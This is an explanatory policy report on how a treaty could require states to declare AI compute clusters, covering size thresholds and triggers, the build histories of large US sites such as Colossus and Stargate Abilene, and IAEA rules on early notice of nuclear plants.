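# Declaring AI clusters that are being built, expanded or rewired

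## What would a treaty ask owners of AI clusters to declare?

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task, such as training a large language model. Several researchers have proposed that states declare their large clusters to one another or to an international inspectorate, much as they declare nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A declaration is a state's formal statement about a facility it has or plans. No treaty known to be in force requires declarations of AI clusters. Such a treaty would need a threshold, meaning the computing capacity above which a cluster counts, and a trigger, meaning the event that starts the duty to declare. The trigger is hard to choose because owners usually build clusters in phases, add chips, change the wiring and eventually take the equipment apart.

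### The parts of a cluster

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Manufacturers mount several of them, often eight, in a server, and operators stack the servers in racks. The interconnect is the network that carries data between chips and servers, and it determines whether the hardware can work as one machine. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange intermediate results every few seconds or faster, so a slow link leaves most of them idle. A hall of chips with a poor interconnect is closer to a collection of small clusters. The chips also draw a lot of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, so the building needs a large power supply and a cooling plant to match. A site is the land and buildings, finished or not, under one operator, and it may house more than one cluster.

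The usual unit of size is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip (about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second). A site's installed capacity is the sum of the theoretical peaks of all the chips in place, whether or not they have been switched on.

Electrical load is another possible measure. A US executive order of July 2025 on data-centre permits (Federal Register, 2025) applies to any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Its list of the components these projects depend on begins with transmission lines, gas pipelines and substations. An owner knows the load long before the first chip arrives, which will matter in choosing what triggers a declaration.

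### What a declaration is for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors check that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the owner claims, and they check that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. They need a list of what the owner has declared to do either job. If a state has declared 30,000 chips in a hall and inspectors count 40,000, they can ask the state to explain the difference. Without a declaration, they would have nothing to compare their count with.

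If a treaty obliges states to declare every cluster above the threshold, failing to declare one is a violation regardless of the software it runs, and nobody has to prove that the owner was training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues write that a treaty could likewise define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume it conceals a substantive one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

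Arms control agreements have used declarations for a century. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list precedents for their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exchanged lists of their capital ships and the ships' tonnages, and agreed to notify one another when they replaced a ship. The START I treaty of 1991 came with a classified agreement on the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic arms. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

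A state that intends to cheat will leave its hidden clusters off the list, so the value of a declaration depends on how well others can search for them. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, because of their footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000. Below that, they rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports, follow sales records and interview technicians. These are estimates by advocates of a treaty, though the physical reasoning behind the upper figure is sound. A register of clusters would also reveal where strategic assets are, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of those who hold it.

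### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are talking about AI risks more than they were a year ago, but the public record of those talks covers models, tests and incidents. None of the initiatives below, as reported, requires owners to declare clusters.

The broadest effort is at the United Nations. Its scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could cause catastrophic harm, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within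 a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A day later he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework could one day contain a register of clusters, but so far Guterres has only requested it.

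Any such treaty would need the participation of the United States and China, which have agreed on something narrower. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House wording reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says President Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert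 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Unlike reports through an incident channel, declarations would have to be made before anything had gone wrong.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose working toward it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. The duty to declare is only a proposal, and the closest thing to it in law is a US domestic measure that is no longer in force.

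### Two definitions of a cluster

That measure was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on large computing clusters and gave a provisional definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023). A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The links could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

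An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents. However, the definition did not specify a number format. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is about 50,000 chips if 8-bit operations are counted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

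The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times lower. Any set of AI chips above that size is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them perform workloads together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building qualify because they hold 24 chips, but two do not because they hold exactly 16.

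The draft closes the gap over number formats with a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. At 16 bits, an H100 performs 495 trillion of them per second, for a score of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same.

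The two thresholds differ because they serve different purposes. The executive order was meant to collect information from a handful of very large companies. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22, and they estimate that 16 H100s can reach 10^22 in about a week. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rule would not affect private individuals. A looser limit would let a cheat train one model across many small groups of chips.

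Both definitions describe a cluster that already exists, and neither sets a date on which a building site becomes one. Applied to the same site, they would give different dates. Under the draft, 17 H100s still in their crates in a loading bay would appear to qualify, because the chips only need to be in the same place. The order covers connected machines with a given maximum capacity, so about 101,000 H100s would have to be connected before the site qualified.

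The order's reporting duty covered an earlier stage than its definition did. It applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". The words "develop" and "potential" suggest that unfinished clusters counted, but the order did not specify how far along they had to be. The Commerce Department tried to settle this in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), under which companies would have reported every quarter any clusters they planned to acquire or develop within six months. The proposal also raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-data-centre condition, so several buildings joined by fast links could count as one cluster. Scher and colleagues instead deal with change through advance notice of chip transfers and a register that states update at intervals.

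### The life of a site

The possible triggers lie along a sequence that most large sites follow.

| Stage | What happens | Trigger or duty that could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The owner commits money and fixes a design | Planned capacity |
| Permits | Authorities rule on land use, generators and the grid connection | Planned capacity, now on paper outside the company |
| Building shell | Contractors lay foundations and put up walls and a roof | Start of construction |
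| Power and cooling | Crews install substations, transformers and chillers | Electrical load |
| Chips | Servers arrive and crews mount them in racks | Arrival of chips, or installed capacity |
| Network | Crews connect the servers | Completion of the interconnect |
| Tests | Engineers look for faults and run benchmarks | Commissioning, or measured peak |
| Operation | Users train or run models | Measured peak, if it comes from real work |
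| Expansion | The owner adds halls or swaps in faster chips | Updated declaration |
| Rewiring | New links join clusters, or crews split one into several | Updated declaration |
| Dismantling | Chips leave the site or go for destruction | End of the duty |

Planned capacity is the computing capacity a site should have once all its approved phases are complete. It gives the earliest notice but has the weakest evidence behind it, since plans change and inspectors cannot count chips that have not been delivered, whereas they can count installed capacity. Commissioning is the testing and handover after which a cluster, or one phase of it, is ready for work. It normally leaves records, but the owner and its contractors decide when it is complete. Measured peak is the highest performance a cluster has shown in a test or in use. It is the most direct evidence of what the cluster can do, but it exists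 only after somebody has chosen to run the test or workload.

The stages overlap at real sites. One hall may be operating while engineers test a second and a third is still a concrete floor, so a rule that applies to the whole site can require a declaration at a very different time from a rule that applies to each cluster. Suppose an owner plans four halls of 30,000 H100-equivalents each, and a treaty adopts the 16-bit threshold of about 101,000. If the rule is based on planned capacity, the owner must declare the site when they decide to build it, possibly before construction starts. If it is based on installed capacity across the site, the owner doesn't have to declare until the fourth hall is installed, because the first three hold only 90,000. If the treaty instead counts clusters by their interconnect, the site could hold all 120,000 H100-equivalents without containing a declarable cluster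 until fast links connect the four halls.

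## How fast are AI clusters built and enlarged?

Builders of the largest AI sites have taken between four months and three and a half years to get from the first earthworks to a working cluster. Once a site is running, the next phase can follow within ten weeks.

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose open database covers 96 large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff study satellite images, permits and company statements, and count the cooling units outside each building to estimate how much electricity the hardware inside can use. This figure, which Epoch calls IT power, excludes cooling and lighting, which add another 20 to 50%. Where the owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch infers their type and number from the IT power and data on which companies own which chips. It then converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak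 8-bit speeds. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, most of it in the United States, and all the histories in this section are of American sites.

The dates are less certain than they look. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time for fitting out and for installing racks and the network. It postpones the date if power or cooling is missing. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the day a site first draws power and others from the day a cluster first comes online.

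### Colossus in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first Colossus cluster inside a former Electrolux factory. On 2 September 2024 Musk posted that 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", in a message reproduced by Fortune (2024). Counting back gives a start in the first days of May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction work, a new road, to 24 April, which makes 131 days. The 122-day claim therefore holds up as a construction time, although the number of chips running on the last day is Musk's own figure. Fortune also reported that xAI chose the site only in June, which cannot be right if work had begun by then; June is more likely when the choice became public.

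xAI took about five months to double its cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 chips, not the 92 days it claims in *Our gigafactory of compute*. The same page gives 276 days from ground-breaking to 200,000 chips, and subtracting the 122 days for the first phase leaves 154. Epoch dates the second 100,000 chips to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first. xAI can reach 92 only by counting from about two months after the first phase was running, and it doesn't explain what it counted from.

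The build times reported for the second site, Colossus 2, also depend on when the count starts. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, said in its amended share prospectus (*S-1/A*) that it brought the first 110,000 chips online in 91 days and another 110,000 in 64. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the start of land clearing at 28 February 2025, the first cluster at about 19 October, nearly eight months later, and the second at about 6 April 2026, five and a half months after the first. SpaceX probably started counting when the hall was ready for equipment, though the prospectus does not define the start.

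Musk also announced capacity before it existed. In January 2026 he declared Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts (GW) by April, as Teslarati reported. Epoch could find only about 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Months later, SpaceX's prospectus put Colossus 1 and 2 together at about 1 GW. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 came close to 1 GW of IT power in June 2026, five months after the announcement, and will pass 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months late. However, Epoch's page on Colossus 2 lists the site at 946 MW, while an undated Epoch ranking lists it at 1,246 MW.

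### Stargate in Abilene

Stargate is a group of sites planned for OpenAI. At the first, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, reports that the first building's shell was complete that December. Oracle delivered the first racks about six months later, in June 2025. By late September, about three months after that, Building 1 was full and running with about 50,000 chips.

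Later buildings fell behind schedule. Permits listed March 2026 for Buildings 3 and 4, and on 17 April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted them as running, for a total of 0.6 GW including cooling. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch halved its estimate and noted the change in its *Changelog*. Outside analysts had thus been wrong by a factor of two about the capacity running at one of the most closely watched sites in the world. Epoch now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started running in late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release to show that they were still not online in June.

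The firmest figure came from Oracle's earnings call on 10 September, when an executive said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were in place and ready. Epoch extrapolated its date for the last two buildings, 1 November, from the pace of earlier ones. If that date is right, the site reached its planned 1.2 GW of total power about 29 months after crews began clearing the land.

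### Anthropic's largest site

Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, crews started clearing land in February 2024 and seven buildings were running by June 2025. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months, which would mean April 2025. It also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were in use. The date these seven buildings began operating could therefore be recorded as April, June or October 2025, depending on the source and what it counts.

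Amazon's chief of cloud computing said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running on the campus, which is consistent with seven buildings. There is less evidence for the later phases. Epoch can't use its cooling model because these buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment, so it relies on permits, finished roofs and the pace of earlier phases. Amazon plans 2.2 GW for the whole campus. Epoch estimates 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026, with the next 14 buildings due in March 2028.

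### Meta's two sites

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, consists of ordinary data centres, leased buildings and weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts its operating capacity at 471 MW at the end of August 2026 and projects 1,022 MW by the third quarter of 2028. An infrared drone video supports the August figure by showing heat from the roof vents of four tents in a row of six. The adjacent gas plant was running at about 69% of its capacity, close to the proportion of tents in that row giving off heat. Twelve more tents further north looked finished but had no power.

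Meta plans a far larger cluster, Hyperion, in Louisiana, but no chips are running there yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Crews began clearing land in December 2024, and three of the nine main buildings were complete by September 2026, with their cooling nearly installed. Epoch doesn't expect the site to operate until the end of 2028, when the utility is due to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW. If Meta finds no interim power, the three finished buildings will sit idle for more than two years.

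The table gives Epoch's estimate of the capacity running at each site as successive phases opened.

| Site | Date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Sep 2024 | 139 | 100,000 | Musk's post |
| | Feb 2025 | 278 | 200,000 | Company statements |
| | Jul 2025 | 340 | 276,000 | Company statements |
| Colossus 2 | Oct 2025 | 239 | 278,000 | Prospectus and images |
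| | Apr 2026 | 490 | 556,000 | Prospectus and images |
| | Jun 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | Count of cooling units and turbines |
| Abilene | Sep 2025 | 103 | 127,000 | Crusoe announcement and images |
| | Dec 2025 | 206 | 255,000 | State building filing and images |
| | May 2026 | 412 | 509,000 | Extrapolation from Oracle's post |
| | Sep 2026 | 618 | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| | Nov 2026 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |
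| New Carlisle | Jun 2025 | 398 | 300,000 | Finished roofs |
| | Dec 2025 | 626 | 471,000 | Finished roofs and generators |
| | Mar 2026 | 910 | 686,000 | Pace of earlier buildings |
| | Oct 2026 | 1,037 | 818,000 | Finished roofs, plus time for testing |
| Prometheus | Oct 2025 | 76 | 87,000 | Images |
| | Jan 2026 | 368 | 419,000 | Images |
| | Aug 2026 | 471 | 536,000 | Infrared drone video |
| Hyperion | Nov 2026 | 0 | 0 | Images and utility schedule |

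### What sets the pace

Most of the long delays come from waiting for electricity. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests. Many developers now generate power on site, but lead times for the most efficient gas turbines have also reached seven years. For Abilene, Crusoe therefore bought turbines derived from aircraft engines.

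At Colossus 2, SpaceX brought in portable turbines, which Mississippi allowed to run for up to a year without air permits. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that state regulators had counted 69 of them by July 2026, with about 1,775 MW of capacity. Musk did not announce a large connection to the regional grid until 29 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). By then the site's first cluster had been running for 13 months, so its owner could have truthfully told an inspectorate that the site was still waiting for that connection while the cluster was already running.

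On-site power also has drawbacks. Equipment problems took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to reporting cited by Cleanview. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site. That same month New Carlisle, which uses grid power, passed 1 GW of total power, about five times as much as Abilene had.

Shortages of chips and cooling can also slow a site's growth. Fortune reported that the doubling of Colossus, which Musk announced in 2024, depended on obtaining 50,000 newer H200 chips. In January 2026, the visible shortage at Colossus 2 was in cooling.

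These constraints explain why a shell can stand empty for months and then fill in weeks. Epoch puts the cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. An owner who takes delivery of that equipment before the power is on leaves two-thirds of the investment idle while newer chips come to market. Once power and cooling work, comparatively little work remains. NVIDIA's GB200 systems hold 72 chips per rack, so 50,000 chips at Abilene come to about 700 racks. NVIDIA, as cited by Lockwood, says that training at the first Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training may have begun on only part of the cluster, but by Epoch's figures the cluster still grew from 25,000 chips to 100,000 in the three weeks to 2 September.

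Converting an existing building avoids the slowest part of the structural work, which is clearing the ground, pouring foundations, and putting up walls and a roof. SpaceX says the industry benchmark for building a 100 MW data centre on open land is about two years, compared with its 122 days in the old factory. That benchmark overstates the advantage, since Crusoe built from bare ground at Abilene in 16 months, but the conversion still took only about a quarter of that time. An old industrial site may also have power lines. Cleanview notes that xAI bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that still had high-voltage lines to a nearby gas plant.

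Tents also save time on new land. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) records eight weeks between land clearing and the first structures at a Meta tent project. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring to planners, also examined 138 US projects due in 2025. It found that the median site came online five months earlier than older baselines predicted and that large sites took no longer than small ones.

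### Plans that grew, shrank or stopped

Meta has repeatedly enlarged its plan for Hyperion. It bought another 1,400 acres in 2026, and the utility now plans to build ten gas plants instead of three, according to The Next Web. In February, Fortune (2026) found heavy equipment and utility markings on land west of the original site, while Meta said it had shared nothing about further phases. SpaceX raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW, with 3.6 GW under construction, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026).

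Other planned expansions were cancelled or paused. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW, so the total planned capacity stayed about the same. Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Public opposition is also growing. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the United States rejected data-centre projects in the November 2026 elections.

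Developers announced nearly 600 US projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 GW. By April, SynMax expected about 200 of them, totalling around 10 GW, to be finished on time. That would leave about two-thirds of the announced capacity unfinished at the end of 2026, though some of it will be late rather than cancelled.

### New chips in old halls

An owner can also raise capacity without constructing a new building. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 B200s to the first Colossus, in the same factory. This raised the number of chips by 15% but the capacity by 38%, because each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

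Replacing old chips would have a larger effect. By Epoch's figures, the original Colossus cluster had about 0.72 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power, while the Blackwell chips at Abilene have 1.23. Refilling an H100 hall with Blackwell chips would therefore multiply its capacity by 1.7 on the same electricity supply. A hall of 60,000 H100s would go from well under a threshold of 101,000 H100-equivalents to slightly above it. The chips that Epoch expects at Hyperion, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, would multiply the hall's original capacity by 3.5.

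It is unclear how often owners replace the chips in an existing hall with a newer generation. None of the six histories above includes such a replacement, which is unsurprising because the oldest of these clusters has been running for little more than two years. Epoch's changelog mentions that Meta retrofitted existing data centres with 129,000 H100s, but gives no dates. Outside observers could easily miss a swap, because they usually infer the type of chip from the power supply and the opening date.

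A refit may still be visible from outside. At Colossus, workers replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers in the autumn of 2025. Epoch lowered its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents during the work and restored it in November. The lower figure reflected how much capacity xAI could cool, and there is no evidence that any chips were removed.

### From decision to operation

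The time from decision to ground-breaking is the least documented interval, because companies seldom publish when they decided to build. For New Carlisle, WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, a weak source, puts site selection in late 2022, a little over a year before land clearing and nearly two years before Amazon's own date for ground-breaking. At the first Colossus the gap was probably weeks or a few months, but no reliable date for the decision is public. Announcement dates are a poor substitute for decision dates, because a project can be announced after work has begun. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025, almost eight months after crews had started clearing land at Abilene.

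The later intervals follow from Epoch's dates, rounded because the dates themselves may be weeks out.

| Site | First earthworks to first operation | Gaps between later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (converted factory) | 4 months | 5½ and 5 months |
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 5½ and 2 months |
| Abilene | 16 months | 3, 5, 3½ and 2 months |
| New Carlisle | 16 months | 6, 3 and 7 months; 17 projected for the next |
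| Prometheus | 42 months | 3 and 7½ months |
| Hyperion | 48 months (projected) | 12 months (projected) |

Build times for smaller sites fall within this range. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* gives 27 months from land clearing to first operation, and two other sites in the database took 21 and 26 months.

Expansion is faster and more regular than first construction, and most gaps between expansions last two to seven months. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 quadrupled in capacity in the eight months after its first cluster opened. If its owner had declared it in October 2025 and updated the entry once a year, the entry would have shown only a quarter of the site's actual capacity in June 2026.

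## How do nuclear inspectors treat an unfinished plant?

Large nuclear plants also often take five years or more to build, and the IAEA has had a rule since the 1970s on when states should report them. The rule has changed once, in 1992. Before then, a state normally did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The IAEA now expects a first notice as soon as the state decides to build, which can give it years of warning instead of months.

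The rule's place in the law has caused as much trouble as its wording. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that no nuclear material goes into bombs. The state must supply design information for each new plant, describing its layout, equipment and flow of nuclear material. The standard agreement requires this "as early as possible" before material enters the plant, but leaves the deadline to Code 3.1 of a more detailed document called the subsidiary arrangements.

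### The 180-day rule

Under the original wording of the rule, design information was due "normally not later than 180 days before" the plant was scheduled to receive nuclear material for the first time. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), an IAEA report on Iran, gives this wording in a footnote. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the same period.

That deadline suited a system built to account for uranium and plutonium. An empty plant had none to track, and six months gave inspectors time to choose measuring points and install cameras.

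A state could finish a whole plant before it had to tell anyone about it. This weakness was most serious for enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 and can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. It had an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and was building a near-copy at Ash Sharqat. Iraq had plainly broken its agreement by processing uranium at Tarmiya without declaring it. But Ash Sharqat had not yet received any uranium, so Iraq could argue that it did not have to declare that plant.

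Iran was in a similar position a decade later. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran still had the original Code 3.1 and had not brought uranium into the plant, so keeping the construction secret was probably lawful, although Iran had broken other safeguards rules elsewhere. A late trigger therefore shortens the warning and also makes the secrecy legal, so other governments can't cite a violation when an intelligence service finds the building.

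### What changed in 1992

In February 1992, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors took note of a proposal for states to provide design information early, and the IAEA then rewrote Code 3.1 to match, according to its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The new text bound a state only after the IAEA exchanged letters with its government to add it to that government's subsidiary arrangements, and Iran accepted it only in 2003.

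Modified Code 3.1 has a series of deadlines.

| Event | What the state supplies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first |
| Design work | Further details | As the design develops, from project definition through to commissioning |
| Start of construction | Completed questionnaire, based on preliminary construction plans | At least 180 days before |
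| First nuclear material | Completed questionnaire, based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before |
| Decision to make a significant change | Description of the proposed change | As soon as the state takes the decision |
| Completion of that change | Description of the change as built | As soon as possible afterwards |

The Board kept the old deadline for describing the finished plant, shown in the fourth row, and added earlier duties. A state that gives an inaccurate first notice therefore has to correct it several times before the plant can run.

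The first notice needs very little detail. The IAEA's guidance gives "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each" as an example of a sufficient one. The state adds the location, drawings and process layouts later, as the owner settles them. This answers a common objection to early triggers, that plans are too vague to declare, because the state only has to declare what it has decided so far.

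The phrase "whichever comes first" covers countries where one body decides to build and another gives permission. If a utility's board commits itself in March and the regulator approves the project in November, the notice is due in March. A deadline tied to a decision is harder to check than one tied to a delivery, because outsiders can photograph a truck bringing equipment to a site but usually have to take the state's word for the date of a decision.

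Under the code, a plant that is half-built when an agreement enters into force counts as an existing plant, and the state must submit a completed questionnaire within 60 days. A treaty on AI clusters would need a similar clause from its first day, because sites such as Meta's Hyperion would already be under construction.

The nuclear time limits would transfer less easily to AI clusters. Notice 180 days before construction is a modest requirement for a reactor, but xAI built its entire first Colossus cluster in less time. Notice for that cluster would have been due in October 2023, probably before xAI had chosen the building in Memphis.

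Small users have lighter duties. A laboratory does not count as a facility if it customarily uses no more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The effective kilogram is a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. Such a laboratory does not have to report until 180 days before its first nuclear material arrives, no matter when its owner decided to build it.

States with very little nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. The IAEA's publications are inconsistent about what the original protocol requires. The guidance includes these states among those that must report plans for a new plant as early as possible, but the glossary exempts them from providing early design information. In 2005 the Board called the original protocol a weakness and approved a revised one. A state that has decided to build a nuclear facility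 is not eligible for the revised protocol, so it loses its exemption when early notice becomes useful.

### From questionnaire to repeat visits

A state reports a plant on a design information questionnaire, a standard IAEA form with different versions for different types of plant. The state enters the plant's purpose, nominal capacity and location, the arrangement of its important equipment, and the route nuclear material will take through it. The state must also describe how the operator will measure and account for that material. Some of this information could apply to any industrial site, but much of it is there so that inspectors can follow the material.

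IAEA staff then carry out a design information examination, largely at their desks, to establish whether the state has supplied everything they need to plan their checks. They divide the plant into areas where the operator must account for everything that enters and leaves, and they choose where to measure it. A plant with several process lines may have many measurement points, each of which may need a camera, a seal or a scale.

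During the examination, the staff also draw up the essential equipment list, which the IAEA tailors to each facility. It contains the equipment, systems and structures the plant needs to operate. For an enrichment plant, it would normally include the centrifuges (the spinning machines that separate the isotopes) and the stations where uranium gas enters and leaves. The list includes items that could affect the plant's status, function, capability or inventory, so it also helps inspectors judge progress. A hall with power and pipework but no centrifuges cannot enrich uranium yet, even if it looks complete from outside. Years later, inspectors can use the same list to judge whether a plant that the state calls closed could still run.

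The state and the IAEA also use the questionnaire as the basis for a facility attachment, which they negotiate separately for each plant. The attachment covers the practical arrangements for inspection. The general rule on reporting changes is short, so the attachment also specifies which later changes to the plant the state must report in advance.

During design information verification, inspectors visit the plant and compare it with the state's questionnaire. Visits can begin while the plant is under construction, and the IAEA holds that its right to verify a design runs from before construction until final decommissioning. It can therefore check an empty building as well as one that contains uranium. If the building differs from the questionnaire, the state has to explain the difference or correct the questionnaire.

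Inspectors return while the plant is operating, because a correct questionnaire can become out of date. The state must report a significant change as soon as it decides to make one, since inspectors may have to move cameras or add equipment before the work is finished. The state's nuclear authority therefore needs to hear from operators while they are still considering a modification. A plant manager who reports a modification only after the work is done has already caused a breach, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

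Early information can also save money. If inspectors know where they want cameras, builders can lay the cables and fix the brackets while the walls are still open. The IAEA presents this as a benefit for operators, and it is probably the part of the system that companies would accept most readily.

### What construction hides

Some parts of a plant are visible for only a few weeks during construction. Before workers pour a concrete floor, an inspector can see which pipes will run through it and where they lead. Afterwards, only the pipes' ends are visible, and an extra branch that could carry material away from the measuring points may leave no trace on the surface. Later construction also hides openings that the builders seal, spaces under a fuel pond and the true thickness of a wall.

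Radiation closes off other areas permanently. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and the cells that hold its tanks and pipes become too radioactive for people to enter once the plant starts operating. During construction of Japan's Rokkasho plant, inspectors used laser scanners to record the pipework in these cells. The scans gave them an independent record to compare with the operator's drawings.

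Inspectors who arrive late can recover some of what they missed by asking for construction records, interviewing engineers, measuring rooms from the inside and looking for unexplained gaps in the floor plan. However, the state controls most of the records and can coach the engineers. When inspectors first visited Iran's Fordow plant in October 2009, Iran had already dug the tunnels and done much of the construction inside a mountain. The IAEA had not observed the earlier work itself, so it had to ask Iran when it had designed the plant and for what purpose.

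### Iran's retreat from early notice

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, after the disclosure of Natanz. In March 2007, a few days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions on it, Iran told the IAEA that it was returning to the 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could alter the subsidiary arrangements alone.

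The dispute became urgent on 21 September 2009, when Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France made the site public four days later. Their intelligence services had been watching it for some time. Iran expected to start the plant in 2011, so the declaration was more than a year early under the original rule but at least two years late under the modified one.

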